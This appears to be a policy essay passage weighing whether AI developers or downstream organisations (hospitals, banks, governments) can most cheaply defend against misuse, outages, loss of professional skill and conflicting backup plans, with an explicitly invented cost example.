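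Developers and their critics disagree about which defence against misuse takes the least effort. Google DeepMind and its competitors put safeguards on the model, where one filter protects everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences near the target, which also work against attackers who use no AI or a freely downloadable model. Each approach probably suits different dangers. Safeguards on the model suit new pathogens, because it is hard to defend a whole population against one, while defences near the target suit fraudulent email, which is fairly easy to filter.

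The cheapest way to guard against outages depends on how many customers need protection. As an invented example, suppose a developer could prevent most long outages by spending $30 million a year on spare capacity, while a hospital could prepare for them with drills costing $50,000 a year. With 200 dependent hospitals, the drills would cost $10 million a year in total, which is less than the spare capacity. With 1,000, they would cost $50 million, and it would be cheaper for the developer to act. This comparison leaves out that drills also prepare a hospital for a withdrawal of the service, a cyberattack or a cut cable, while spare servers protect against far fewer problems.

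Loss of skill fails nearly every test. A developer can't make a doctor practise without its software, and it wouldn't know if the doctor had stopped doing so. Hospitals and professional bodies can deal with this much better, for example by scheduling regular sessions without AI. One could object that developers choose how a product teaches or replaces its users. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers suggests that the product's design may matter a little.

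Neither a developer nor its customers can do much to stop customers' backup plans from conflicting. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all rely on the same model, their backup plans may depend on the same outside help, and none of them can see the others' plans. A government can require all three to report which model they use and what they would do without it, then work out whether the plans would still succeed if everyone needed them on the same day.
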